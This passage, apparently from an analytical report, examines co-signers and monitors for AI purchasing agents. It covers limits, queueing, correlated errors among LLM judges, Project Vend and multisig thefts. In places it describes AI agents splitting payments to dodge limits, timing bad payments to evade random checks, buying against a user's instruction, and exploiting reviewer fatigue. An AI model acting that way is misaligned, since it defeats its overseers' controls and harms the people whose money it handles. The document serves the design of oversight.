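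The agent should not apply the tests to itself, whoever sets them. Shankar S, who also responded to the consultation, points out that in the FSB's June examples people step in when the AI's output has a low confidence score, or when software detects that a customer is frustrated. An agent that is confidently wrong would not trigger the confidence test. The bank or the co-signer can instead get the amount, the age of the account and the type of action from its own records.

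### Why a limit per payment needs a limit on the total

A thief who controls the agent can avoid the $25,000 limit by making smaller payments. Forty payments of $24,900 come to $996,000, and none of them needs a co-signature. An agent could also start splitting payments on its own if it learns that small ones go through faster.

The company therefore needs a cumulative limit as well. A single cap on daily spending would be too loose, because payments below $25,000 normally come to almost $1.5 million a day. The cap would have to be higher than that, perhaps $1.6 million, and a thief could take at least $100,000 without reaching it. Caps on particular recipients can be much tighter. The company might require a co-signature once payments to one account exceed $40,000 in a week, or once combined payments to all accounts added to its records in the past month exceed $50,000 in a day. The second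 cap limits a thief who spreads the money over many new accounts.

The spending total should cover the previous 24 hours. If it resets at midnight, an agent can spend the full allowance at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later. The bank should also deduct a payment from the allowance as soon as the agent requests it. Otherwise, two agents acting at the same moment could both spend the same remaining $40,000.

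A total can miss actions that are harmful only in combination. Ramasamy S, in *Response to Consultation*, asks the FSB to give more attention to such risks where one agent hands work to another. For example, one agent might add a supplier to the approved list, another might update its bank details, and a third might pay it. Stephen T warns of networks of agents that launder money by using disposable sub-agents to disperse it continuously, taking seconds where people would take days. A bank that counts only the payments passing through it would see a small part of such a scheme, but a co-signer that works with several banks might see more.

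### How long a request waits

Suppose the co-signer employs one reviewer, who can clear 12 requests an hour, or one every five minutes on average. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the mean time from a request's arrival to the decision is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the clearing rate and *λ* the arrival rate. Over an eight-hour day, the 20 large payments arrive at 2.5 an hour. *W* is then 1/9.5 of an hour, or about six minutes, and the review itself takes up five of those. The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast as the reviewer runs out of spare time.

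| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 21% | 6 minutes | 9% |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 78% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 88% |

The last column matters because EP-QUORUM by default requires all approvals of a payment to fall within a 15-minute window. If the controller signs before the request goes to the co-signer, about two of the 20 large payments will miss that window on an ordinary day, so the controller will have to sign them again. At 11 requests an hour, most would miss it. The company can allow a longer window, but then a stolen or mistaken approval stays usable for longer.

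The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one reviewer handles them in order, and that nobody withdraws a request. It also assumes that the queue has had time to settle and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. Real reviews may be more regular, which would shorten the delay. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average turnaround at 11 requests an hour would fall from 60 minutes to about 33. Turnaround will also be somewhat faster than the formula predicts if the reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue. It will be slower if requests arrive in batches. If the agent submits all 20 large payments at nine o'clock, they take over 50 minutes on average and the last takes 100, even though the reviewer has nothing to do for most of the day.

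Sending all 1,000 payments to the co-signer would mean 125 requests an hour. Ten reviewers can clear only 120 an hour, so the backlog would grow all day. The co-signer therefore needs at least 11 reviewers. With 11 sharing one queue, a decision takes about 12 minutes on average. With a separate queue for each reviewer, it takes more than an hour and a half, because some reviewers sit idle while requests pile up for others.

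For the same reason, an outside co-signer can be cheaper than an internal one. If four companies each send 2.5 requests an hour and use their own reviewers, they would need four reviewers, one each, to get answers in about six minutes, and those reviewers would be idle most of the time. Two reviewers shared by all four companies would be just as fast.

The cost of a delay depends more on the action than on the amount. Holding the $40,000 pump payment for an hour costs about 23 cents in interest at 5 percent a year, and nothing if the invoice is not due for a month. But an hour's wait could be very expensive for a company whose website is down while its agent is trying to buy extra computing capacity. Such an agent needs either a co-signer with spare reviewers or an allowance it can spend without a co-signature.

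### Habitual approval

Fast answers are of little use if the reviewer has stopped reading the requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes Forestell, a Visa executive, who predicts that after a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Visa has a commercial interest in the answer, but a thousand uneventful approvals would persuade many people that checking is a waste of time, whether or not they turn approvals off.

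Anyone reviewing the purchasing agent's payments faces the same temptation, because approving them all unread will be right 995 times in 1,000. If large payments go wrong as often as small ones, a reviewer who sees only the 20 large payments each day will come across a wrong one about once every ten working days.

It is hard to tell from approval rates whether a reviewer is careless. If 5 of 1,000 payments should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 995 and a careless one all 1,000. On a typical day with 20 requests, both would approve all 20. A high approval rate is evidence of carelessness only if one also knows how many requests should have been refused. Chan and colleagues describe deference to automated systems, which makes carelessness a plausible explanation but does not establish it in a particular case.

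Attackers can exploit tired reviewers. Stephen T lists exploiting "oversight fatigue" among the risks of agents. A thief who controls an agent could submit 50 dull requests before the fraudulent one, or wait until late on a Friday. In the paper attached to GOLDAi's response, Sprung argues that someone who approves by reflex, or lacks the time or context to judge, is not an independent check. Sprung sells a competing approach, in which fixed rules authorise most actions, but the point applies to any co-signer.

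One remedy is to require reviewers to do some of the checking before they can approve a request. A reviewer might have to look up the supplier's account number in a separate record and type it in, so that software can compare it with the payment. Suppose this lengthens the average review from five minutes to six. At 2.5 requests an hour, the average time to a decision rises from about six minutes to eight, which seems worthwhile. At 11 an hour, the reviewer would never catch up. A company that wants careful reviews therefore has to send fewer requests or pay for more reviewers.

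### Approving the instruction instead of the purchase

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that this safeguard will not and should not last, because an agent that asks about every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and the founder of Integria AI, expects users to approve the instruction instead and leave the purchases to the agent. OpenAI and Visa have signalled similar plans. When they announced their partnership in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when to require approval.

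Such an instruction is a mandate, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such a record. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop sees a valid login, perhaps one the user authorised weeks earlier. Only the company that provides the agent has the instruction not to buy.

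In the system Luitel proposes, the provider turns the user's request into limits that other companies' software can read, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user approves these limits before the agent starts, and the provider signs them along with the agent's identity and a reference number for the task. The shop checks the signed limits at checkout and, in this example, blocks the sale. If the agent passes the job to another agent, the same limits apply. AP2 meets some of these requirements, but it does not settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the records.

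A mandate can't show that the agent understood what the user wanted. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

That example is also a fairly good argument for ChatGPT Wallet's present design, because a user who had to approve the flights would probably have noticed the dates. Wagman instead proposes a fuller mandate that records the user's priorities and acceptable trade-offs, and specifies when the agent must ask first, as in "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That instruction applies the same reversibility test, but lets the user set it. Luitel likewise suggests that a bank transfer or the release of medical records could require fresh confirmation even when a mandate exists. The practical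 disagreement is therefore about how many purchases should still need the user's approval. Asking about each one seems excessive for groceries. For nonrefundable flights, it takes the user a minute, and the user knows things about the trip that a mandate probably won't include.

A fuller mandate would help an independent co-signer too. An outsider can more easily check that a purchase fits a signed instruction to replace the pump at one site for under $45,000 than judge whether the company needs a pump. But a merchant who saw that instruction would learn how much the buyer is willing to pay. Wagman wants merchants' agents to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing the user's private instructions. A co-signer could make this possible by reading the full mandate and telling the merchant only that the purchase complies.

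Banks already use a version of this for decisions that are too numerous to review individually. The Asian Banker describes a case study from the FSB's June report in which a large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The system has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules and contributed to a year-on-year fall of more than 20 percent in fraud losses. It was useful even though analysts had to approve every rule, but the figures don't show how much their approval contributed. The risk is that one mistaken approval affects every transaction the rule covers.

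### Objection periods and random checks

A company can also let payments go ahead after a delay unless the co-signer objects. If the purchasing agent's payments all wait 24 hours, a single reviewer can examine the 96 most suspicious of the 1,000 and let the rest go through. A backlog at the co-signer no longer delays payments beyond the 24 hours. This suits supplier invoices, which are often due weeks later, but doesn't work for purchases that must happen within minutes.

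An objection period has the same weakness as default approval in *counter-sign*. An attacker only has to keep the co-signer from answering for a day, or hide one bad payment among hundreds that look equally suspicious. An objection period is therefore a poor substitute for a required signature on the largest payments, but a reasonable addition for the rest.

Random checks need even less work. If the co-signer examines 5 percent of payments before they go out, the reviewer spends about four hours a day on 50 payments. On average, the sample includes one of the company's wrong payments every four days, so it prevents few isolated mistakes. Random checks work better against repeated fraud. If a thief makes 14 false payments, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will be checked, and with 45 the chance is 90 percent. But before the 14th payment, the first 13 could already have brought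 in more than $320,000 at $24,900 each.

Auditors use a better method, monetary-unit sampling, in which larger payments are more likely to be reviewed. The co-signer could review every payment of $25,000 or more, one in ten payments of $2,500, and one in a hundred of $250. This would add fewer than 60 reviews a day to the 20 for large payments, bringing the total to about ten an hour. One reviewer could handle that and reach a decision within about 30 minutes of submission, on average.

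It also takes away most of the benefit of splitting payments. If a thief divides $40,000 into 16 payments of $2,500, there is still an 81 percent chance that the co-signer will examine at least one of them. Using smaller payments barely helps, because the chance never falls below about 80 percent. For this to work, someone other than the operator has to make the random selection, and only after the agent has committed to the payment. An agent that could predict the selection would send the bad payments when they weren't going to be examined.

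## How many errors a second signature catches

Random selection determines which payments the co-signer sees, but the review helps only if the co-signer judges them well. Its mistakes are either *missed errors*, which are wrong payments it approves, or *false refusals*, which are proper payments it refuses. A co-signer could avoid all missed errors by refusing everything, or all false refusals by approving everything, so judging a co-signer requires both rates.

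Suppose the co-signer is an automated service, cheap enough to check all 1,000 of the purchasing agent's daily payments. It catches 80 percent of wrong payments and refuses 2 percent of proper ones. On an average day, it stops four of the five wrong payments and refuses about 20 of the 995 proper ones, so only about one refusal in six is correct.

The reason is that proper payments outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1. If *p* is the share of payments that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the co-signer catches, and *f* the share of proper payments that it refuses, the share of refusals that are correct is

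*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The same co-signer's refusals are correct much more often on riskier payments. If one in 20 first payments to a new account is wrong, about two refusals in three are correct. Company staff who find that five refusals in six are mistakes will probably start looking for ways around the co-signer.

The service prevents $8,000 of losses a day, so before its fee it can still save the company money if each false refusal costs less than about $400. Sorting out a refused invoice may take one phone call, but refusing an urgent order could cost far more.

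### One approval or all of them

Adding signers changes the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and whether each rises or falls depends on how many signers have to agree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. For example, an inventor whom one firm turns down can take the idea to another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

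Suppose the company adds a second co-signer that is as good as the first and makes its errors independently. If both must approve, a wrong payment gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. But a proper payment must also pass both checks, so the false refusal rate rises from 2 percent to 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent. If either approval is enough, the co-signers refuse almost no proper payments, but they miss 36 percent of wrong ones.

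| Rule | Wrong payments stopped, out of 5 | Proper payments refused, out of 995 | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One co-signer | 4.0 | 20 | 17% |
| Two, both must approve | 4.8 | 39 | 11% |
| Two, either may approve | 3.2 | 0.4 | 89% |
| Three, two must approve | 4.5 | 1.2 | 79% |
| Three, all must approve | 4.96 | 59 | 8% |

A second required signature is a worse bargain than the first. Each day it saves another $1,600 and adds almost 20 false refusals, so it is worth having only if a false refusal costs less than about $80, which is doubtful for ordinary invoices. A second signature is much easier to justify for an action such as deleting a hospital's records, where a missed error would do far more harm than a delay.

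Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of error compared with a single co-signer, because one signer's mistake alone can neither release a wrong payment nor block a proper one. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best committee size and level of consensus, weighing the two kinds of error against the cost of more evaluation. For the purchasing agent, the drawbacks are that the company pays for up to three reviews and that the outside co-signer loses its veto, since the other two can approve a payment without it.

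*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), an earlier paper by the same economists, argues that enough decision makers, suitably arranged, can eliminate errors altogether, provided they do better than chance. Only the cost of adding signers prevents this. Nine co-signers of the quality assumed here, voting by majority, would miss about 2 percent of wrong payments and refuse fewer than one proper payment in a million. But this works only if they make their mistakes independently.

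### Misses with a shared cause

A good enough forgery can fool both co-signers for the same reason. Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure, and they often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the model divides a component's failures into those that happen independently and a share, β, that comes from a cause common to all the components. If each co-signer misses a share *m* of wrong payments, the share that both miss is about

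β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)².

Suppose *m* is 0.2 and half of each co-signer's misses have a shared cause, so β is 0.5. The pair then misses about 0.1 + 0.1² = 11 percent of wrong payments instead of 4 percent. Requiring a third signature lowers this only to 10.1 percent, and more signers can't bring it below 10. Requiring two approvals out of three doesn't solve the problem either, because the shared 10 percent remains under any voting rule. If half of false refusals also have a shared cause, requiring two signatures blocks slightly fewer proper payments, about 3 percent instead of 4.

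Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the *coupling factor*, the common feature that exposes several components to it. If two pressure sensors take readings from the same pipe and solids block it, the blockage is the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, staff, procedures and interface, all of which two co-signers could easily share.

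Two co-signers that run the same language model tend to misread the same invoices. Even a person and a machine can miss the same fraud if they rely on the same data. For example, if a fraudster has altered the company's supplier list, both will find a match when they check the supplier's account number against it. Two people who use the same approval software also both rely on what it displays, a weakness that thieves have exploited in multisignature wallets.

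The agent's own summary can also lead both signers to make the same error. If the agent mistakes a quotation for an invoice and describes it as "invoice for pump, as ordered", both may approve it unless one of them opens the document. In Schrock's draft, every approver sees the same reason from the agent, so a convincing but false reason reaches all of them.

A company can reduce the number of forgeries both signers miss by improving detection, which helps whether or not the signers' errors are related, or by making those errors less related. For the latter, the outside co-signer could confirm the account number with the supplier's bank and read the original invoice before the agent's summary.

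A β of one half is very high by engineering standards. A checklist in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, gives values between 0.5 and 10 percent, depending on the component, and an older checklist goes up to 30 percent. With a β of 10 percent, two co-signers would together miss about 5 percent of wrong payments, close to the figure for independent errors. But these checklists are for components such as valves and sensors, which nobody is trying to fool. A thief who finds a forgery that fools both co-signers will use it again, and for that type of fraud β may be close to 100 percent.

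### Different models, similar mistakes

A company that uses AI models from two different developers as co-signers could still be paying twice for nearly the same check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models with the same developer or underlying architecture made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

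*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, reported results consistent with this pattern for more recent models. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 test cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate for independent errors. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 63 percent. The figure may not carry over to AI co-signers, because checking payments is a different task from comparing answers, but a β of one half seems a reasonable assumption for them.

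This is not a reason to prefer weak models. The results imply that two of these strong judges were both wrong in about 5 percent of cases. The small open models in the same study were right only about 66 percent of the time, so two of them would both be wrong in nearly 12 percent of cases even if their errors were unrelated. A strong model and a small one did make quite different mistakes, but a small model with the same error rate on payments would refuse about a third of the proper ones.

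Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

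People may make better second signers in this respect. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A person who checks an AI agent's payments may therefore notice different things, unless they only read the agent's summary.

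A veto makes better use of disagreement than a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, because the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong answer. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. If any of 15 co-signers could block a payment, at least one would probably object to almost every wrong payment. However, if each co-signer mistakenly refused 2 percent of proper payments, independently of the others, together they would block 26 percent of proper payments.

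The test closest to co-signing is *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), in which three small models accepted or rejected factual claims, some of which contained a planted error. When the error was a wrong number, requiring two acceptances out of three let through 43 percent of the false claims. Requiring all three cut this to 20 percent but raised the share of true claims rejected from 42 to 73 percent. Even among false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three models accepted 16 percent, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent.

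Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, and none of these shared misses remained. This suggests that, for co-signing payments, access to a reliable outside record may help more than another opinion. Salfeld-Nebgen's rule-checker is based on the same idea.

When a simple keyword search supplied the references for a set of scientific claims, the panel still accepted few false claims, but it accepted only 30 percent of true ones, down from 60 percent. References also made the panel accept more claims that contradicted themselves, 14 percent compared with about 1 percent without references. And if every co-signer relies on the same record, a flaw in that record can cause them all to fail.

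The co-signer's errors need to differ from the agent's as well. The agent has already judged the five wrong payments a day to be right. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. This happened because the graders marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. A co-signer that catches 80 percent of a standard set of wrong payments may therefore catch a much smaller share of those made by an agent built on the same model.

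### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a real example of one AI agent approving another's decisions. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the first phase Claudius lost money, partly because customers could talk it into selling at a loss. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

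Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. That ratio alone doesn't prove that Cash was careless, because Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved approval. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which is more revealing because both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gave up only part. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash.

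In one case both agents clearly missed the same error. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that the two agents had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. It also suspects that training the model to be helpful made both agents too accommodating.

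Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a product request, and its quotes became more realistic. This fits Zhou and Lin's finding about references. But Anthropic also introduced newer models and better tools during the second phase, so it's unclear exactly how much each change contributed.

### Double-checking medicines

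Hospitals have long used a human version of the two-signature rule. For many medicines, two nurses must verify details such as the drug, dose and patient before one of them gives the medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies these details without relying on the first. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows what the first found and mostly confirms it.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. Of 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 got an independent one and more than 92 percent got a primed check, though an auditor who looked only at the signatures would have found excellent compliance. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse, even though a double check took 6.4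 minutes on average.

Doses that nurses double-checked when they didn't have to had fewer and less serious errors, according to a summary of *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Choosing to check may make people more attentive. But the nurses who asked for a second check may also have been more careful to begin with, and an observational study cannot easily rule that out.

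*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes primed checking as "performative at best" and as a way of meeting the requirement for two signatures. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A controller could easily think the same about a monthly invoice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists other obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with deliberate errors, participants completed a median of only one of the double check's seven steps.

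*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older, somewhat more favourable comparison, which found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a reduction of 29 percent. If a second co-signer caught only 29 percent of the wrong payments that the first had missed, the pair would still miss about 14 percent of all wrong payments, compared with 11 percent for signers who share half their misses.

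These studies are fairly strong evidence against primed checks but provide much less evidence about independent ones. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the nurses checked independently.

### When each signer relies on the other

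Each of two signers may also put in less effort than a single signer would. In the running example, the first co-signer saves $8,000 a day, but the second saves only $1,600, because the first has already stopped most of the payments that the second would catch. Careful work by the first is also worth only $1,600 a day if it expects the second to be careful, so both have a reason to hurry.

The benefit of a second signature disappears if each co-signer catches only 55 percent of wrong payments instead of 80. Two independent co-signers then miss 0.45², or about 20 percent, the same as one careful co-signer alone. If half of their misses have a shared cause, the benefit disappears when each catches only 66 percent. These figures assume that both signers are honest. A co-signer that deliberately helps a thief adds no protection.

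The order of signing can contribute to the problem. When EP-QUORUM links the approvals, the co-signer can tell that the controller has already approved, and knowing this can influence the second review. Software could avoid this by hiding the controller's approval until the co-signer has recorded a decision, and only then adding the link.

Another option is to give the signers different jobs. The controller could check that the company needs the pump while the co-signer confirms the account number with the supplier's bank. Neither could then assume that the other would catch a mistake. Anthropic thinks a clear separation of roles partly explains why another agent in Project Vend, which handled custom merchandise, worked out better than Cash. But each kind of error then gets only one check, so if the co-signer misses 20 percent of false account numbers, all of those get through. For the most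 expensive kinds of error, it is probably better for both signers to check, using separate sources.

A company can measure how often its own signers miss errors by planting wrong payments among the real ones and cancelling any approved ones before money moves. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to find the mistakes that judges share. Out of 100 planted payments, two independent co-signers should both miss about four, while two who share half their misses should both miss about 11. Real payments can't provide this figure reliably, because a wrong payment that both signers approve may never be discovered. The planted payments should include forged invoices, altered supplier records and misleading summaries from the agent, since a test with only simple typing errors would make the signers look more independent than they are.

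## What multisignature custody shows about co-signers

Exchanges, which hold cryptocurrency for their customers, have given outside firms a key to their wallets since at least 2015. This form of custody is the closest thing to a real trial of independent co-signers. Its failures are unusually well documented because the transactions are public and investigators can often reconstruct a theft signature by signature.

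### What the outside key is meant to stop

In a two-of-three wallet whose backup key stays offline, a thief who breaks into the customer's computers or a dishonest employee of the co-signer gets only one key. Before signing, the co-signer's software usually checks the payment against rules the customer chose, such as a daily limit or an *allowlist* of addresses that may receive money.

Who holds the third key matters a great deal. CoinDesk's *What the Bitfinex Hack Means for Bitcoin Multi-Sig Security* describes two ways of dividing the keys at the exchange Bitfinex, whose co-signer was the custody company BitGo. For customers who lent or borrowed for margin trading, Bitfinex, BitGo and the customer held one key each. For other traders, Bitfinex held two keys and BitGo one.

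Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a policy group that BitGo helps fund, preferred a third version, in which customers can pay on their own and the exchange keeps only a recovery key. A thief inside the exchange would then have to attack every customer separately. But nobody would check the customers' payments, so this version offers little to a company worried about its agent.

A *time lock* is a waiting period that a wallet enforces. It can hold an approved transfer for a day so that somebody has time to cancel it. It can also let a recovery key work alone after, say, six months, so that losing a key to a two-of-two wallet no longer freezes the money for good.

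### Bitfinex and BitGo

Bitfinex's chief financial officer, Giancarlo Devasini, wrote that BitGo's system made it impossible for users to lose bitcoins through a hack of Bitfinex. About a year later, in August 2016, a thief took from Bitfinex more than 119,000 bitcoin, then worth $71 million, in just over three hours.

One of Bitfinex's owners commissioned an investigation from the consultancy Ledger Labs, but the results were never published. *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023), from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes a version that reporters later obtained. OCCRP could not independently confirm the findings. Bitfinex did not dispute the document's authenticity, but called the analysis incomplete and incorrect and blamed negligence by other parties.

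According to Ledger Labs, any significant operation needed two of three security keys, and Bitfinex kept two of them on one device. The thief obtained two security tokens, one linked to a general "admin" email address and one to Devasini, and used them to raise the daily withdrawal limit in less than a minute. Bitfinex had no allowlist and had not adopted other controls that BitGo proposed. It remains unclear whether the thief broke into the device that held the two keys.

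Protos' *‘Giancarlo’ keys managed poorly says post-hack Bitfinex security report* describes the result as a bypass of BitGo's withdrawal limits. BitGo's software therefore probably signed the withdrawals because they were within the limit and came from its own customer's account. The raised limit is the best clue, because a thief who held two wallet keys could have moved the funds without BitGo and would have had no reason to raise the limit.

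BitGo's chief executive, Mike Belshe, said that its software "functioned correctly", which may well be true. The software enforced a limit that Bitfinex could change, so anyone who could pass for Bitfinex could change it too. BitGo could have delayed any increase in the limit by 24 hours, or called someone at Bitfinex first. It also had reason to be suspicious, since by CoinDesk's estimate the thief was taking the equivalent of nearly a sixth of the exchange's monthly volume.

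### WazirX and Liminal

WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $235 million on 18 July 2024 from a wallet that required four of six signatures. WazirX held five of the keys and Liminal, a custody technology company, held the sixth. Normally three WazirX employees signed a transfer, and Liminal's software then checked it against WazirX's policies and gave the final approval.

The thief wanted approval for one instruction, which would replace the wallet's program with a program the thief controlled. As *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* explains, each transaction from the wallet carried the next number in a sequence. Signatures on the thief's instruction would become worthless as soon as any ordinary transfer used up that number. The thief therefore had to collect three signatures while making every real transfer fail. Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* describes how this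 happened:

1. An employee tried to send some GALA, a cryptocurrency token, but actually signed the thief's instruction. Liminal's software saw that the signature did not match the transfer it had prepared and refused the request. The thief kept the signature.
2. A second employee tried to send GALA, with the same result.
3. A third employee approved a transfer of digital dollars that two colleagues had already signed correctly. This third signature was again for the thief's instruction. Liminal's key approved the transfer anyway, and the blockchain rejected it because one signature was invalid.
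4. The thief submitted the instruction with all three collected signatures, and Liminal's key approved it.

After that, the thief could empty the wallet without anyone's signature.

Liminal says that its key "acts at the behest of authorizations from WazirX's platform" and adds the final approval once enough of WazirX's employees have signed. It also says that the thief had put legitimate details in the fields its software used to check WazirX's policies. According to the outside analysis, Liminal's software probably compared signatures with the intended transfer only when an employee created a request, not when a colleague added a signature to an existing one. The analysis also raises the possibility that the allowlist covered only ordinary transfers, and so did not apply to an instruction that changed the wallet itself.

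The two companies still disagreed about whose equipment the thief had compromised. WazirX said that Liminal's interface had displayed something different from what WazirX employees signed, and that the employees used separate hardware wallets (small devices that store keys) in three locations. Liminal said that its own systems were intact and that three WazirX computers had sent it altered data. *WazirX hacked but Liminal is to blame?*, an independent commentary, points out that at least one company must be wrong and holds both partly at fault. It argues that WazirX relied too heavily on Liminal and did no checks of its own, and that Liminal misleadingly said the malicious transactions took place outside its platform, although its own signer had executed the crucial one.

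Liminal's later reply, *WazirX Incident Update*, described the company's service as a software subscription in which only WazirX could initiate transactions. If so, WazirX may have thought it was paying for someone to judge each transaction when it was paying for an automatic last step.

Whoever was right about the computers, the outside key had made the wallet weaker. If Liminal's key signs whenever three employees have signed, a thief needs only three of WazirX's five keys and a login to Liminal's service. A wallet that required four of those five keys, with no co-signer, would have been harder to rob. Liminal also had no dependable veto, because four WazirX employees could have moved funds without its key.

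Liminal didn't need to understand the malicious program to refuse the transaction. The wallet had completed 1,719 transactions, and the theft was the only one that used a "delegatecall", an instruction that lets another program run with the wallet's powers. Neither company had set a rule against delegatecalls.

The two refusals were correct, but the employees saw only an error message and nobody stopped to investigate. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* recommends a 24-hour pause after any failed signature. It also suggests choosing the signers at random, which would have forced the thief to infect more computers in advance. But random selection would not have helped much once three of the five signers' computers were infected, because any group of three would then include at least one signer with an infected computer. The thief could have spoiled each transfer until all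 three signers with infected computers had signed.

### Bybit

The wallet that the exchange Bybit lost on 21 February 2025 required at least three signatures, all from Bybit's own signers. The signers had separate keys but approved transactions through the same website, run by the wallet software company Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, trace the loss of more than $1.4 billion to one Safe developer's computer, which the attackers used to alter the site's code.

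The altered code worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer went to approve a routine transfer, the code saved a copy, sent a different instruction to the signer's wallet, and restored the original details once the signer had approved, so the next signer also saw the routine transfer. As at WazirX, the instruction they actually signed replaced the shared wallet's program.

The signers' own wallets may have shown the real instruction, but in a form very hard to read. The main signs of trouble were a 1 in place of the usual 0, which marked a delegatecall, and a long string of code. Even an attentive signer might have let this pass, because Bybit had approved a similar-looking instruction five weeks earlier. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and signed without verifying what they were approving.

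Safe's server also missed a chance to catch the fraud automatically. It passed the transfer from one signer to the next and apparently accepted signatures that did not match the details it stored. Liminal's software had caught this mismatch twice. Safe has since added a check for it.

### Three more thefts in 2026

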